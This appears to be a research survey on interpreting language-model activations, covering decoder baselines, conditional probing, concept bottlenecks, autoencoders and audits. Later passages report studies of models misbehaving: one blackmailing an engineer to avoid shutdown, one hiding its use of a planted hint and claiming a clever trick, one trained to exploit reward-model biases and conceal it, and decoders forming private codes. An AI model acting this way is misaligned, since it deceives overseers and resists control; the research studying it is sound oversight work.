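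Researchers in language processing developed this kind of check for a different problem. In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. A system that never sees the premise should do no better than a baseline that always guesses the most common label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone for ten datasets, and it clearly beat this baseline on six. On SNLI, the classifier scored 69.0% and the baseline 34.3%. Crowdworkers had written SNLI's hypotheses to fit a given label, and some of the words they chose revealed the label.

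*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) sets out the procedure in four steps. The researcher decides which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and tests it on the reduced test set. High accuracy means that a model can solve the dataset, at least partly, without the missing input, but the paper warns that low accuracy does not show that the dataset is free of shortcuts.

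They built a version of SNLI to prove the point. They made three copies of each example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model gets the same sentence with three conflicting labels, so it cannot beat chance, while a model given both sentences can copy the label from the premise. In another version, they put one code word in the premise and one in the hypothesis, chosen so that the pair identified the label but neither word did alone.

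The original SNLI has subtler patterns of this kind. A classifier scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. When Feng and colleagues gave the hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise as well, accuracy rose to 74.6%, so adding it corrected 15% of that model's errors. For example, the model correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction once it had the noun "camera". In two of the three most similar training examples, a child smiles at a camera.

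*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes in a review of this literature that success with partial input shows that a cue exists, but not that models use it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes a separate line of work that tests for use by altering examples and checking whether a full-input model changes its answer. Similarly, a good score without the state shows that a shortcut is available to decoders, but further tests must establish whether a particular decoder uses it.

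### Four baselines for a decoder

A decoder can be right without the state for several reasons, so a study needs more than one baseline.

| Baseline | What it receives | Route it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | Q | Label frequencies and general knowledge |
| Prompt and question | X and Q | Everything the baseline can work out from the prompt, with the help of its own knowledge |
| Untrained target | Q and activations from a copy of the target model with random weights | Recovery of prompt features from activations that no learned computation has shaped |
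| Recovered text | Q and the text that a separate model reconstructs from H | Text inversion followed by inference from the text |

Each baseline needs the same data and effort as the decoder under test. If the researcher trained the decoder, the baseline should have the same labelled examples, a similar number of trainable weights, the same number of updates, and the same hyperparameter search. If the decoder only needed a prompt, the baseline should have the same wording, the same limit on answer length, and the same number of attempts.

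Patchscopes gets many attempts at each question. Li and colleagues show how much this matters by sampling an ordinary Llama model just as many times, without giving it any activations. On questions about invented people, the ordinary model scored 0.19 for both favourite sports and favourite board games, while Patchscopes, with activations, scored 0.24 and 0.27.

In the digits example, the question-only baseline scores 55% by always answering "no carry". The prompt-and-question baseline scores 100%, since even a linear probe on one-hot digits can predict the carry. A decoder with a perfect score is therefore 45 points above the first baseline but only level with the second. A study that reported only the first baseline would make the decoder look far more informative than it is.

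For the untrained-target baseline, the researcher keeps the target model's architecture, randomizes its weights, runs the same prompts and trains a new decoder on the activations. An untrained network's activations still contain information about its input. If its token vectors have at least ten entries, the vectors for the ten digits are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear probe can still assign each digit its value and predict the carry from the sum of those values. This is also why an MLP probe did far better than guessing on the randomly reset GPT-2 described earlier.

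However, the untrained copy can understate the shortcut. Training may make the prompt's words easier to extract, as the lower control accuracy on the reset GPT-2 suggests. Verbalizers may also work poorly on activations from a random network, because they usually start as copies of the trained target. A low score on this baseline is therefore weaker evidence against a shortcut than a low score with the prompt itself.

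The recovered-text baseline needs two models. The first, an inverter, learns to reproduce prompts from their activations, preferably by training on text unrelated to the test questions so that it can't learn the answers. The second receives the reconstructed prompt and the question. Because it receives no activations, its correct answers must come from the reconstructed words and its own knowledge.

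### Six tasks that the prompt alone can answer

Li and colleagues applied the prompt-only baseline to six tasks that earlier studies had used to evaluate verbalizers. Each item consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as United States, currency, dollar. The target model processes a fragment of text that mentions the subject, and the verbalizer must name the object. In one item, the fragment is "Balearic islands. Paella is a characteristic", the question is about the country of origin, and the correct answer is Spain.

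Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct each served as both target and verbalizer. A decoder trained on LatentQA received the activations of every token from one layer, while Patchscopes received the activation of a single token. The scores for both methods are averages over source layers 1 to 15. For the baseline, the same model received the original text followed by the question, with no special training. Every method could generate up to 20 tokens, and an answer counted as correct if the object appeared anywhere in them.

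| Task (number of examples) | Llama: trained verbalizer | Llama: Patchscopes | Llama: prompt only | Ministral: trained verbalizer | Ministral: Patchscopes | Ministral: prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency (128) | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Food's country (36) | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position (1,344) | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
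| Athlete's sport (1,088) | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Product's company (864) | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation (176) | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

On average, the trained verbalizer did no better than a baseline using only the prompt on Llama, and did worse on Ministral. Li and colleagues conclude that these tasks do not require privileged information, and that a verbalizer's success on them provides little information about the target model beyond the text it has processed.

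On Llama, the trained verbalizer beat the baseline on both athlete tasks by statistically significant margins, which the averages don't show. Those two tasks contain two thirds of the examples, but each counts only as much in the average as the food task, which has 36 questions. If we weight each task by its number of examples instead, the verbalizer leads on Llama by about 0.71 to 0.66, and the baseline leads on Ministral by about 0.69 to 0.66.

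The verbalizer's lead on athletes may come from the format of the answers. LatentQA training teaches a decoder to answer briefly, and the prompt-only baseline had no such training. Li and colleagues note that a wordy model can run out of tokens before it reaches the answer. This disadvantage strengthens the conclusion where the baseline tied or won, but leaves open why the verbalizer did better on athletes.

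Patchscopes scored below the prompt baseline on every task in the table except one, where they nearly tied, even though it had extra attempts. Its scores were also unstable. When Li and colleagues ran their released code in sequence instead of across several GPUs, Patchscopes' average on Llama rose from 0.38 to 0.49, and its score on athletes' sports rose from 0.73 to 0.86, above the baseline's 0.76. Paraphrasing the question about food cut performance by as much as 60% in one case. Small gaps between a decoder and a baseline therefore mean little unless they persist across repeated runs and several phrasings.

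Two methods with equal accuracy can get different questions right. *Auditing Failure Attribution* notes that a difference in accuracy equals gains minus losses, and so reports the losses separately. For a verbalizer, the gains would be the questions it answers correctly but the prompt-only baseline misses. These are the examples most worth inspecting for privileged information, although some will come from lucky guesses or differences in format.

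### Answering from recovered text

The prompt-only result leaves a gap in the argument because the verbalizer receives activations, not the prompt. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the activations preserve enough of the text to answer the same questions.

They built the inverter by inserting layer-15 activations into a copy of Llama and training it to output the passage that had produced them. The training text was 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset, and contained none of the six tasks. They stopped after about one pass through the data because the model had learned the task quickly. On the six tasks, the inverter's reconstructions had a BLEU score of 95.5 (BLEU measures overlap in word sequences, and 100 means identical text). The same procedure on Ministral gave 95.9.

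Reconstruction from the last token's activation alone was much harder. Llama had a BLEU score of 6.5, and T5-Base, a smaller model with a separate encoder, scored 13.3. These reconstructions often kept a sentence's structure but lost its details. For instance, T5-Base changed the date of a United States release from 2 May 2003 to 23 September 2003.

Li and colleagues then gave the recovered text and the question to a model that never saw the activations. They tried the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama and a copy they had trained on LatentQA with text in place of activations. The table compares these answers on Llama with those of the verbalizers. In the last column, the ordinary Llama answered from text reconstructed by T5-Base.

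| Task | Trained verbalizer, layer 15 | Text from all tokens, ordinary Llama | Text from all tokens, trained Llama | Patchscopes, any target layer | Patchscopes, one target layer | Text from one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Food | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Position | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Sport | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
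| Company | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Constellation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

With text from all tokens, the ordinary Llama matched or beat the verbalizer on four tasks and did worse on the two about athletes. Li and colleagues' own figures for athletes contradict their claim that inversion always does better when both methods use a single layer. On Ministral, the recovered text did better than the verbalizer's layer average on every task except athletes' positions, where the text scored 0.55 and the verbalizer 0.59.

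Text recovered from one token was less competitive, beating Patchscopes on currency, food and company but falling well behind on both athlete tasks and on constellations. Much of this gap comes from the scoring, which counted Patchscopes as correct if it succeeded at any target layer. When limited to a single target layer, Patchscopes scored below the recovered text on every task except constellations, where both scored close to zero.

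Matching the training data is not enough to make a text-only baseline fair. On athletes' sports, the trained text-only model scored 0.39, while the ordinary Llama scored 0.76 on the same recovered text. A researcher who ran only the trained model would have seen the verbalizer lead by 44 points and might have attributed that lead to the activations. It is safer to run both models and compare the decoder with the better one.

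These results show that text inversion could account for most of the trained verbalizer's accuracy, but not that the verbalizer works this way, since the inverter learned from millions of passages a skill that LatentQA does not teach directly. The recovered text could also contain some of the target model's own conclusions. Li and colleagues think this is unlikely because they trained the inverter to reproduce the text exactly, and its BLEU score above 95 leaves little room for such leakage.

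Privileged information is harder to rule out with a single token. In one case, T5-Base replaced "Pizza Hut Park" with "the Emirates Stadium". Pizza Hut Park was also a stadium, but its name does not reveal that. The knowledge may have come from the target model's activation, T5-Base, or the rest of the sentence, so a correct answer based on such a reconstruction could contain some privileged information.

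The shortcut also depends on whether the decoder can interpret the activations. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to verbalize Llama's activations, it scored 0.20 or less on every task, although it answers the same questions well from text. They caution that inadequate training may explain the low scores. Whatever the cause, Ministral's knowledge of currencies and athletes helped little when it could not recover who or what the question was about.

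### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from a decoder's can hide what the activations contribute. Suppose an activation encodes a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous, as with "run", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are unambiguous, so a decoder given only this activation would do worse than a baseline given only the word. The subtraction would give a negative number, even though the activation contains information that the word does not.

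Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline's information to both probes. Let $B$ be that information. One probe receives $B$ together with a vector of zeros, and the other receives $B$ together with the activations H. The zeros hold the place of the missing activations, so both probes have the same size. The loss of the first minus the loss of the second estimates the conditional usable information:

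$$I_{\mathcal V}(H\to Y\mid B)=\mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-\mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,H).$$

Hewitt and colleagues revisited the comparison of ELMo's layers described earlier, using context-independent word vectors as $B$. With simple subtraction, the first contextual layer had 0.20 bits more usable information about part of speech than the word vectors, and the second had 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halves the difference between the layers. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that part of the first layer's lead came from word identity. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer transformer, part-of-speech information that the word vectors lacked persisted into deeper layers, while information they already contained faded. For named entities and sentiment, conditional probing did not change the pattern across layers.

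To test for a surrogate shortcut, the researcher can let $B$ be the whole prompt. The gain is then the loss with the prompt minus the loss with the prompt and the activations:

$$\text{gain}=\mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)-\mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X,H).$$

In a hypothetical study, a researcher trains three decoders to answer a yes-or-no question and measures each decoder's average loss on new examples. The two answers are equally common, so the uncertainty is 1.0 bit before a decoder sees any input.

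| Decoder's input | Loss (bits) | Reduction from 1.0 bit |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Prompt | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Prompt and activations | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Reported alone, the activations appear to supply 0.55 bits. Subtracting the prompt's 0.60 bits gives −0.05, which would suggest that they add nothing to the prompt. But adding the activations to a decoder that already has the prompt lowers its loss from 0.40 to 0.38 bits, a conditional gain of 0.02 bits. Two runs of the same decoder could easily differ by that much, so the gain needs checking with repeated training runs.

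A decoder that receives both the prompt and the internal state can ignore the state, so its best achievable loss is no higher than that of a decoder that receives only the prompt. The true gain from adding the state therefore cannot be negative. A clearly negative estimate indicates that the larger input made the decoder harder to train or caused it to overfit.

### What a zero gain leaves open

A gain of zero does not show that the target model lacks the candidate state. Z is computed from X, so a decoder that can do the same computation gains nothing from finding Z in H. In the digits example, a linear probe on the one-hot prompt already predicts the carry for all 100 pairs. Adding the target model's activations to the probe's input cannot improve a perfect score, so the gain is zero whether or not the model holds a carry bit, and whether or not a decoder that receives only H would read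 it.

If the decoder had unlimited capacity and data, the gain would be zero for every question and every layer of a known model, because H never contains information that X lacks. Any positive gain therefore depends on the decoder's limits. It means that the target model has performed some computation on X that this family of decoders could not perform, or could not learn to perform from the available examples.

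For example, suppose the probe must predict whether the sum of the two digits is odd or even, and the layer contains an entry that is 1 when the sum is odd and 0 when it is even. A linear probe given only the one-hot prompt can do no better than chance, so its loss is 1 bit. A linear probe that also gets the activations can read this entry and bring its loss close to zero, a gain of about 1 bit. If we give both probes two hidden units, the prompt-only probe can compute the parity itself, and the gain disappears even though the target model and its activations are unchanged.

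A mismatch in capacity can therefore produce a gain even when the target model has computed nothing towards the answer. Suppose the layer now contains only copies of the digits. A researcher who compares a linear probe on the prompt with an MLP on the activations will again find a gain of about 1 bit, but the MLP's hidden units account for all of it. The opposite mismatch can hide a real contribution from the activations. If the prompt-only baseline is a much larger language model than the verbalizer, it may infer a writer's native language from an essay alone, while the verbalizer would need the target model's activations to do so.

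For a verbalizer, the closest baseline is a second copy of the same language model, trained on the same examples for the same number of steps. It receives the prompt, the question and placeholders without activations. Because it trains this way, it can learn to predict answers from the prompt and question alone. Blanking the activations of a verbalizer that has already finished training instead measures how much that verbalizer relies on them.

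Even with matched capacity, a positive gain does not show that the target model has computed Z. For example, if Z is the parity of a sum, the layer might instead hold the sum's last digit in one-hot form, and a linear probe could derive the parity from those ten entries. A gain is evidence that the activations contain useful intermediate work, but the researcher still has to find out which variable the model has computed.

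### Removing what the output reveals

Some probes predict whether the target model is about to make a mistake. Researchers can predict some of these mistakes from the model's output as well as from the prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the highest of these is a common measure of its confidence. A probe that only estimates this number from the activations will predict many errors, but researchers will learn little from it that they couldn't learn from the output.

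Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, removes confidence from the probe's target before training. For each token $i$, he starts with the target model's loss $\ell_i$, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. A linear regression predicts this loss from the highest output probability, $p_i$, and the length of the activation vector, $\lVert h_i\rVert$. The remainder and the new label are

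$$\epsilon_i=\ell_i-\left(\beta_0+\beta_1p_i+\beta_2\lVert h_i\rVert\right),\qquad y_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\epsilon_i>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A label of 1 means the model did worse on this token than its confidence and the length of the vector would suggest. Carmichael fits the regression on training data only and trains a linear probe to predict the label from an activation. He then measures how well the rankings of the probe's scores and the losses agree, again controlling for confidence and vector length.

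On the smallest GPT-2 model, controlling for confidence lowered the rank correlation between probe and loss from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, it removed 60.3% of the correlation on average, with a range from 43.8% to 75.8%, so most of what these probes appeared to detect was available from the output.

Carmichael also tested whether the remainder was an artefact. Adding the entropy of the output distribution, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities, to the controls lowered the GPT-2 figure from 0.289 to 0.211. A stronger control used a small network trained to predict the loss from the final layer's activations, and 0.140 remained after controlling for its predictions. Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.014. Some of the signal in the middle layers was therefore not noise, and the final-layer predictors he tried could not recover it.

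The probe also needs a baseline when it is used as a warning system. On the same GPT-2 model, Carmichael flagged the 20% of tokens that the probe ranked as most likely to be errors, and separately flagged the 20% with the lowest confidence. The probe caught 14.9% of all errors without the confidence monitor also flagging them. A random ranking would catch 13.0% in the same way because it flags different tokens from the monitor, so the probe's advantage over random was 1.9 percentage points.

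Removing confidence still leaves the probe with information about the prompt. Some kinds of text may lead a model to be confidently wrong more often than others, and a probe could recognise them from words preserved in the activations. Carmichael's random baseline does not test for this, because it randomises the probe's weights, not the target model's. A predictor trained on the prompt alone, with the same residual labels, would measure how much of the remaining signal comes from the text.

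## Restricting and auditing what reaches the decoder

A prompt-only baseline estimates how much of a decoder's accuracy the prompt could explain, but it does not keep prompt information out of the decoder. Researchers can try to keep it out by restricting what the decoder receives. After training, they can audit the decoder by changing its inputs and checking which answers change.

### Four channels and their restrictions

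| Channel | Restriction | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at every token | Pass on the activation of a single token | The state may be at another token or spread over several |
| Activations at tokens that name the answer | Pass on only activations from later positions, after the prompt if possible | The state may be weaker there, and attention may have copied the answer forward |
| The question's wording | Let an encoder that never sees the question compress the activations | The encoder may discard what the question needs |
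| The decoder's own knowledge | Pass on the difference between two models' activations on the same prompt | States that both models share disappear |

Text is much harder to reconstruct from a single activation, as the inverter's poor results from the last token showed. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) speculate in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that a verbalizer given one activation is also less able to draw its own conclusions, because it never has the whole context.

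Restricting the decoder's input can make a researcher miss the state by reading the wrong activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that a model suspected it was being tested by generating text descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens from each response. In a scenario where the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, this method flagged fewer responses than a grader that read the responses themselves. The model sometimes wrote down its suspicion, but even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention it.

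Researchers can also restrict which token positions the decoder reads. In "7 + 5 =", the equals sign is a sensible place to look for a carry bit because it comes after both digits and the token itself contains neither digit. But attention may have copied both digits there. By the injectivity theorem, the activation at the last token determines the whole prompt, so reading only this position makes the digits harder to recover but not impossible. In a conversation, a researcher can use positions in the model's reply before it states the answer. The token that opens the reply is often a good choice because it follows the prompt and has no content of its own.

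The wording of a question can suggest its answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained question-answering verbalizers, simple rewordings changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. One rewording replaced "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", which offers an explanation that the verbalizer only has to confirm. An encoder that is not given the question cannot use such a hint, but it must select what information to keep before any question is asked.

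Researchers can't remove a verbalizer's own knowledge, but that knowledge is useful only if the verbalizer can tell what to apply it to. Knowing Alice's country doesn't help if the activations don't show that the prompt is about Alice. To find out what fine-tuning changed, a researcher can run the original model and the fine-tuned copy on the same prompt and give the decoder only the difference between their activations. Whatever both models represent identically cancels out. For example, if the original adding model holds two one-hot digits and the fine-tuned copy holds the same digits plus a carry bit, only the carry bit remains.

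However, the cancellation has to be almost exact. If fine-tuning adds no carry bit but enlarges the digit entries by 1%, the difference consists of both digits at a hundredth of their original size. Activation oracles rescale every vector before inserting it, so an oracle would receive the digits at full strength and could add them.

### A sparse bottleneck

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Transluce, describes a decoder built around a bottleneck. An encoder, which does not receive the question, turns the activation at each token into a short list of active concepts. A language model then uses these lists to answer the question, without receiving the original activations.

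For the activation $a_i$ at token $i$, the encoder computes

$$a_i'=W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,a_i+b\right).$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the constants $b$ give the activation a score for each of 32,768 learned directions, which Huang and colleagues call concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the result into a vector of 4,096 entries, the same length as the activation, which enters the language model at its input layer. The language model is a copy of the target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a small set of extra trainable weights.

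Huang and colleagues first trained both parts together on web text. Each training passage has three consecutive segments of 16 tokens. The target model processes the first two segments, the encoder compresses the layer-15 activations of the middle one, and the language model has to predict the last one, token by token. If $s_t$ is the $t$-th token of the last segment, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{16}\log p\left(s_t\mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1},\,a_1',\dots,a_{16}'\right).$$

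In a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing in any list. Adding a loss term that pulls long-unused concepts towards current activations kept more than 90% of the concepts in use.

Huang and colleagues next trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target model assumes about a user, such as the user's employment or marital status. They kept the encoder frozen, so it could not learn to pass on exactly what these questions required. In one example from the later evaluation, a system message describes the user as a woman, and the user then asks about brain fog. The decoder receives only the activations at the user's message. With enough pretraining, the decoder was as accurate on gender and age, two attributes it had not been trained on, as a LatentQA decoder that received the full activations.

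An answer from this decoder depends on a list of concepts that a researcher can inspect, but the list can still carry text from the prompt. There are about $2^{196}$ ways to choose 16 concepts from 32,768, so the choice alone could convey up to 196 bits per token, before counting the strength of each concept. Identifying one of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary takes 17 bits, so each list could in principle encode eleven tokens of the prompt. A linear encoder will not use all of this capacity, but pretraining rewards it for keeping whatever helps predict the next words, and much of that is in the wording of the text. An automated pipeline often describes the concepts as particular words, such as variations of "jeans" or "denim", or the name "Luis".

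### Secret hints and refusals

Huang and colleagues tested whether the decoder could reveal something the target model conceals. They asked the target for the $i$-th prime, for each $i$ from 9,950 to 9,999, and confirmed that it had not memorised the answers. They then added the answer to the user's message as a "top-secret shortcut", and the target answered correctly. They gave the decoder the target's activations at the user's message and asked it, "Is the assistant using any shortcuts to get the answer?"

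The decoder often revealed the hint. When Huang and colleagues put a similar question to the target model, it tended to claim that it had used a clever mathematical trick. The same decoder with its bottleneck removed at test time did best, and LatentQA did almost as well. With 16 concepts per token, the decoder had some success only after the longest pretraining run tested.

The decoder received activations from the message that contained the hint. A decoder that recovered the words "top-secret shortcut" could infer the rest. One LatentQA answer included "It says the answer is 104693", which reads like text inversion. The target model also used the hint in every test case that contained one, so a decoder that detected only the presence of a hint would have scored as well as one that detected its use. A fairer baseline than asking the target about its own conduct would be to give a separate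 model the user's message and ask it whether the assistant is likely to use a shortcut. The target may be evasive, so its answers don't measure how much the prompt reveals.

In another test, Huang and colleagues added a vector representing a concept, such as oceans, to the activations of the message "Hi." and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. The decoder named the concept more often than LatentQA or the target model did. It can therefore report content that is missing from the prompt, at least when a researcher has added that content to the activations.

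Huang and colleagues also used the concept lists to check a surprising answer from the decoder. Llama refused all of 50 harmful requests and usually gave the user's safety as its reason. When they asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts included "mentions of legal or formal contexts". They count this as independent evidence that legal concerns are present in the model's representations, because a separate pipeline had written the description.

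The 48 cases are weaker evidence than they appear. The same description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active on many harmless prompts, and the count means little unless we know how many. Most of the requests concerned crimes, which could activate a legal concept whether or not legal risk contributed to the refusal. If the concept was active in 48 cases but the decoder mentioned liability in only about half of its answers, the concept alone did not determine what the decoder wrote.

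A parallel case has better support. Llama often gets decimal comparisons wrong, answering for example that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers about these comparisons, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Since "9.11" looks like a date, the prompt alone could explain both results. But Meng and colleagues had already found that suppressing date-related neurons in the target model corrected the error, which is evidence from the target model's own computation.

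### Writing out the recovered text

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* takes the opposite approach and makes text inversion an explicit step. One model turns the activation into text without access to the question, and a second model answers from that text alone. The activation comes from the last token of an input text of up to 64 tokens.

The first model, the inverter, initially learns to reproduce the source text. It then generates eight reconstructions of each training text. Another language model checks whether each reconstruction supports correct answers to a question about the gist and a question about a detail, and a rule checks whether it has kept the names and numbers. Further training makes high-scoring reconstructions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the methods obtained these scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

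| Method | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.380 | 0.465 |
| LatentQA | 0.422 | 0.527 |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | 0.454 | 0.531 |
| Two-stage method, reconstruction training only | 0.346 | 0.433 |
| Two-stage method, after four rounds of further training | 0.625 | 0.623 |

The inverter in the last two rows is Qwen3-4B, which is smaller than the model whose activations it reads. Its lead may partly depend on the scoring, because Qwen3-32B supplied the training rewards, answered the test questions from the recovered text, and judged the answers. The verbalizers in the first three rows had to answer the questions themselves.

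A researcher can read the intermediate text to check where an answer came from. If the text names Alice but not her country, the second model must have supplied the country. If the text gives the wrong name, the inverter has failed, or the activation did not contain the name. On one-sentence medical summaries, the two-stage method invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, while the three verbalizers did so in 87% to 99%. However, the two-stage method recovered the right name in only 3% of cases. It gave the patient's sex correctly 70% of the time, the same score as a model that saw no text.

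The test questions were about the source text, and a model given the medical summaries answered nearly all of them correctly, so a perfect score would show that the inverter had recovered the prompt. The method makes the prompt route visible, but these results do not show access to anything beyond the prompt.

### Scoring a description by reconstruction

Natural language autoencoders dispense with questions and answers. Since nobody has the correct description of an activation, Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* proposes to call a description good if a second model can rebuild the activation from it. For a single activation $h$ and its description $z$, training minimises the average squared error

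$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,$$

where AR is the second model, called the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly.

When the verbalizer and reconstructor started as plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. Both were therefore first trained on summaries of the source texts written by Claude Opus 4.5, so the verbalizer began as a summariser of the prompt. This training brought the explained variance to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that the reconstructor could use, then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

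The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target model's layers up to the one under study, and nothing in the training objective discourages it from remaining one. If a description quoted the whole prompt, the reconstructor could recompute the activation from the quotation, including any candidate state. In the digits example, "the prompt is 7 + 5 =" would be enough to rebuild a carry bit that the description never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this input inversion. They found that descriptions sometimes quoted sentences from the prompt, but full inversion was impossible because descriptions had fewer than 500 tokens and many training texts were longer. They also acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all the tasks they used to measure whether descriptions became more informative.

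An audit of a deliberately misaligned model gives better evidence that the autoencoder has access to something beyond the prompt. The target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, was trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It had learned to exploit many of these biases and to conceal that it did so. The autoencoder's training text did not contain these documents, yet on generic prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?", its descriptions mentioned reward-model bias and sometimes named the Oxford study.

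The verbalizer's own knowledge might explain this, although text inversion cannot. The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained knowledge of the study. A second autoencoder, trained on a later layer of the same model, mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which suggests the activations made some difference. A more direct control would be to give the first verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If it still named the study, the name would have come from its weights.

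In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) objects that a description can pass the reconstruction test even if its claims are false. He took a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative, and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing a claim made a detectable difference for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. Dingeto treats this as a lower bound, since a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when he masked the content words. The score therefore depended mainly on the general topic of the text, which is a feature of the prompt.

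He found a different failure in small autoencoders trained on template stories, where he knew the true content of every activation. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and the reconstructor developed private codes, in which a false statement carries information. For instance, a verbalizer for the adding model could write "the first digit is odd" when there is a carry and "the first digit is even" otherwise. The reconstructor could learn this convention and rebuild the carry bit perfectly, but a human reader would be misled about the first digit.

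To detect such codes, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on the verbalizer's output. Changing a coded claim damaged the reconstruction in 53% to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in 8% to 23% with the independent one. True claims remained important to both reconstructors.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their much larger autoencoders. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French reduced the explained variance only slightly. These tests would expose a code that depends on word choice or order, but they could miss the kind Dingeto describes, since "the first digit is odd" means the same in French and the reconstructor may still use it as a sign of a carry. An independent reconstructor would be a stronger test. In the same study, deleting a true claim worsened reconstruction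 more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable to verify single claims.

### Auditing a trained decoder

Restrictions limit what a decoder could use. A researcher can find out what it does use by keeping the decoder fixed and changing its inputs.

| Audit | If the answers stay the same | If the answers change |
|---|---|---|
| Blank the activations | The decoder answers from the question, label frequencies or its own knowledge | It needs the activations, or the blank input is too unfamiliar for it to work normally |
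| Replace them with noise | As above | It needs some pattern in the activations |
| Swap in activations from another prompt | The answers do not depend on which prompt produced the activations | If they now fit the other prompt, the decoder uses prompt-specific information, which may be words or a state |
| Replace one input at a time | The answer does not need that input, or another input duplicates it | The answer depends on that input |

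Blanking usually means setting the activations to zero. A decoder is rarely trained on zeros and may produce nonsense for that reason alone, so the average activation is a safer replacement. Noise should have the same mean and spread as real activations. If a decoder scores as well on noise as on real activations, its accuracy is not evidence about the target model.

Swapping in activations from another text avoids giving the decoder unfamiliar inputs, because the replacements are real activations. The test works best when the question names its subject. Suppose a researcher asks for Alice's country but supplies activations from a text about Bob. A decoder that names Bob's country has used the activations, while one that still names Alice's has used the question and its own knowledge.

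After a swap, scoring the decoder's answers against both the original prompt and the prompt that supplied the activations helps show whether the decoder uses those activations. In the digits example, 45% of prompts have a carry, so two random prompts have the same carry value with probability $0.45^2+0.55^2=0.505$. A decoder that depends entirely on its activations would therefore match the original prompt's label about half the time, while one that ignores them and always answers "no carry" would score 55%. Scored against the prompt that supplied the activations, the first decoder would get 100% and the second would still get 55%.

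None of these three audits can distinguish text inversion from reading the state. The activations for "7 + 5 =" encode both the digits and any carry bit, so blanking the activations, adding noise to them or swapping them removes or exchanges both together.

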